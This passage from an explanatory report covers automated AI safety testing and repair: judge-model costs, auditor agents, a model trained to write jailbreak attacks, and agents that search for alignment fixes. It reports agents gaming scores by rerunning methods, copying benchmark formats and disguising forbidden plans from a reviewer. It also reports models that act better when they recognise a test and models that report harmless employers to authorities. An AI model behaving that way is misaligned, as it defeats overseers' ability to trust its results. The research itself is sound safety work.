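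In another test, the researchers instructed each of ten models to show a different odd habit, such as flattery, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from ordinary ones. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. Judges can do worse on harder material. FAR.AI's grader, for example, missed nearly a quarter of the successful attacks in a hand-checked sample.

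A developer can correct for a judge's errors by having people grade some of the same transcripts, but that costs money. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calculates when the judge is still worth using. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share θ of conversations in which a model misbehaves, with a standard error of τ. If people do all the grading, the cost is

c_H × θ(1 − θ)/τ²

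where c_H is the price of one human grade. With a judge, the lowest possible cost is

(√(c_H × A) + √(c_L × D))²/τ²

where c_L is the price of one automated grade. A reflects the uncertainty from checking the judge against a limited number of human grades, and D the uncertainty from the limited number of transcripts the judge reads.

In an invented example, θ is 10%, τ is two percentage points, A is 0.03 and D is 0.12. A person charges $150 to grade a transcript, and a model produces and grades one for $3.40. Using only people would require 225 transcripts and cost about $34,000. Adding the model as a judge lowers the cost to $19,000, more than three-quarters of which pays people to grade about 98 transcripts. If the judge were less accurate and A rose to 0.09, using it would save nothing even if it were free.

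The results also depend on the auditor. When Gupta and colleagues changed how much the auditor model reasoned, the ranking of four Claude models shifted considerably, although the same model remained the least biased. *ANCHOR* (2026) trained a specialised auditor and let it work with real coding agents instead of simulated tools. This auditor drew out far more harmful behaviour than Petri did, even when Petri used a stronger auditor model and ANCHOR's own tasks. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor was weak. Meridian Labs advises users to compare scores between runs instead of relying on their absolute size.

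### Training a model to attack

Developers can also train a model specifically to write attacks. Most such models learn from a classifier for offensive or criminal content, so they may be poor at finding other faults. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) aimed to train a model that could pursue any goal described in plain language.

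The training started with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a checklist for judging success. Qwen3-8B then trained on about 36,000 prompts built from these. It received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for an answer in the wrong format.

| Goals | Success before training | Success after training |
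|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 34% | 85% |
| New | 21% | 29% |

A version trained by attacking another copy of Qwen3-8B reached 38% on the new goals. The two rows are not strictly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals and fixed programs judged the new ones. The success rate on some new goals was zero because the automatically written prompts no longer matched what the program was checking.

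The trained model therefore learned something general about attacking, but it improved mostly on goals it had practised. Its successful attacks were also slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. The tests targeted Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which are much easier to attack than a commercial model protected by classifiers. A developer could use an attacking model like this to check for familiar faults after every update, but would still need experts to look for new ones.

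### Repairs from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to automate the repair. A developer would watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block others like them, instead of trying to build a defence that nobody could break. A language model writes many variations on each new jailbreak, and the developer trains an input classifier on them. With one example of each attack strategy, the method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks similar to the examples and more than 15 on different ones.

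Anthropic built its 2025 afternoon patch the same way. The method still needs somebody to notice the first example, and Anthropic and other developers pay bounty hunters and outside experts to do that.

Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, turn each successful attack into a new filter rule and a new training example. Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer safe answers cut the attack success rate from 59.7% to 3.0%. This is weak evidence, because the attacks came from the researchers' own system. Their strictest filter also wrongly blocked 13 of 30 harmless prompts.

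### AI agents that look for repairs

More ambitious automation would have AI invent the training method as well as the examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave this job to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten faults, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in open models with two to seven billion parameters.

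Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the target for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program then tested the result and posted the score for all five to see. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

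(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

If a model's score rose from 0.6 to 0.9, it would close 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five such figures. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20% on average.

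The comparison favours the agents. They could revise their ideas after seeing the scores, while the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of it was luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and suggest that agents find promising methods for people to refine.

But agents cost so much less than researchers that many attempts are practical. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Training 150 versions of the model for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or $225 at an assumed $3 an hour. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours, or $22 an hour including training. At that rate, the 240 agent-hours of work on one fault would cost about $5,300. None of these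 totals includes the cost of the people who designed the experiment.

### What the repairs cost the model

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Their check was too coarse to catch moderate harm, since it let through drops of up to 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in a thousand times. The repairs therefore probably weakened the model's ability to follow instructions.

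The researchers also tested whether a weaker model could repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap with only 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%.

This suggests that a developer could do much of its safety post-training at a small fraction of the current cost. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise a Petri score, and the final comparison also used Petri, so some of the 65% may reflect good performance on Petri rather than good behaviour elsewhere. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that commercial models go through.

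A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, found 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best, but the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

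### Research that has no score

All ten faults had benchmarks, so the agents could always measure their progress. Much safety research has no benchmark, and somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that judgement. Experienced researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The resulting benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident in their ratings and the two proposals' scores were well apart.

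Of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, preferring the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of about five points on 92 pairs, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of 50%.

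TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would work. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on pairs that answered different research questions. But a developer has little reason yet to let a model choose its safety research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automated research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Human reviewers might not notice the errors, because many of the research tasks have no clear criteria for success.

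### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. An implausible user or an obvious temptation can reveal that a Petri scenario is a test. For version 2, Anthropic rewrote the seeds by hand and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo unrealistic messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47%. Some models then overlooked the temptation because it came later and among more routine material. The 47% figure covers only stated suspicions, so it could miss a model that recognised a test without saying so.

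An auditor can run more convincing tests if it has real deployment materials. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. This raised the "realism win rate", which is low when audits are easy to tell from real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their coding tasks did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits had apparently not missed much cheating. Dish, an add-on for Petri 3, goes further by running the target model inside the software its developer uses in deployment.

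It could become harder to check whether a model suspects a test if later models reveal less in their written reasoning. Opus 4.8 still tends to show its attempts to cheat in that reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not. That would affect both automated audits and automated repairs, which use written reasoning to check whether a good score is genuine.

### The work that remains

People still have to check that the tests measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand for each benchmark before using it. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten faults, that comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items. At two minutes each and $150 an hour, the inspection would cost $10,000 to $15,000, more than the total cost of running the agents at $4 an hour. A model could do some of this inspection. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large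 Language Models* puts the cost of checking a 500-task benchmark at $200 to $400.

Deciding what counts as a fault is harder to automate. In Petri's first tests, some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, and a few did so even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A judge model can count these reports, but people have to decide whether a model should ever contact the authorities, and with how much evidence. People also have to decide how models should handle borderline requests for help with biology or computer security, where a wrong decision leads to either over-refusal or harm.

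The remaining expert work limits how far the cost of a cycle can fall. In the earlier invented example, a cycle of testing and repair cost $500,000. If expert judgement made up $200,000 of that and automation cut the rest by 90%, the cycle would cost $230,000. To spend less, a developer would have to ask its experts for fewer decisions, for example by reusing definitions of harm from one model to the next.

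Outside auditors also need access, which cheap software does not provide. The most realistic audits require a developer's own instructions and tools, which the developer may not share. Meridian Labs warns that companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, so an independent auditor who can afford a $600 audit might lose access before finishing it.
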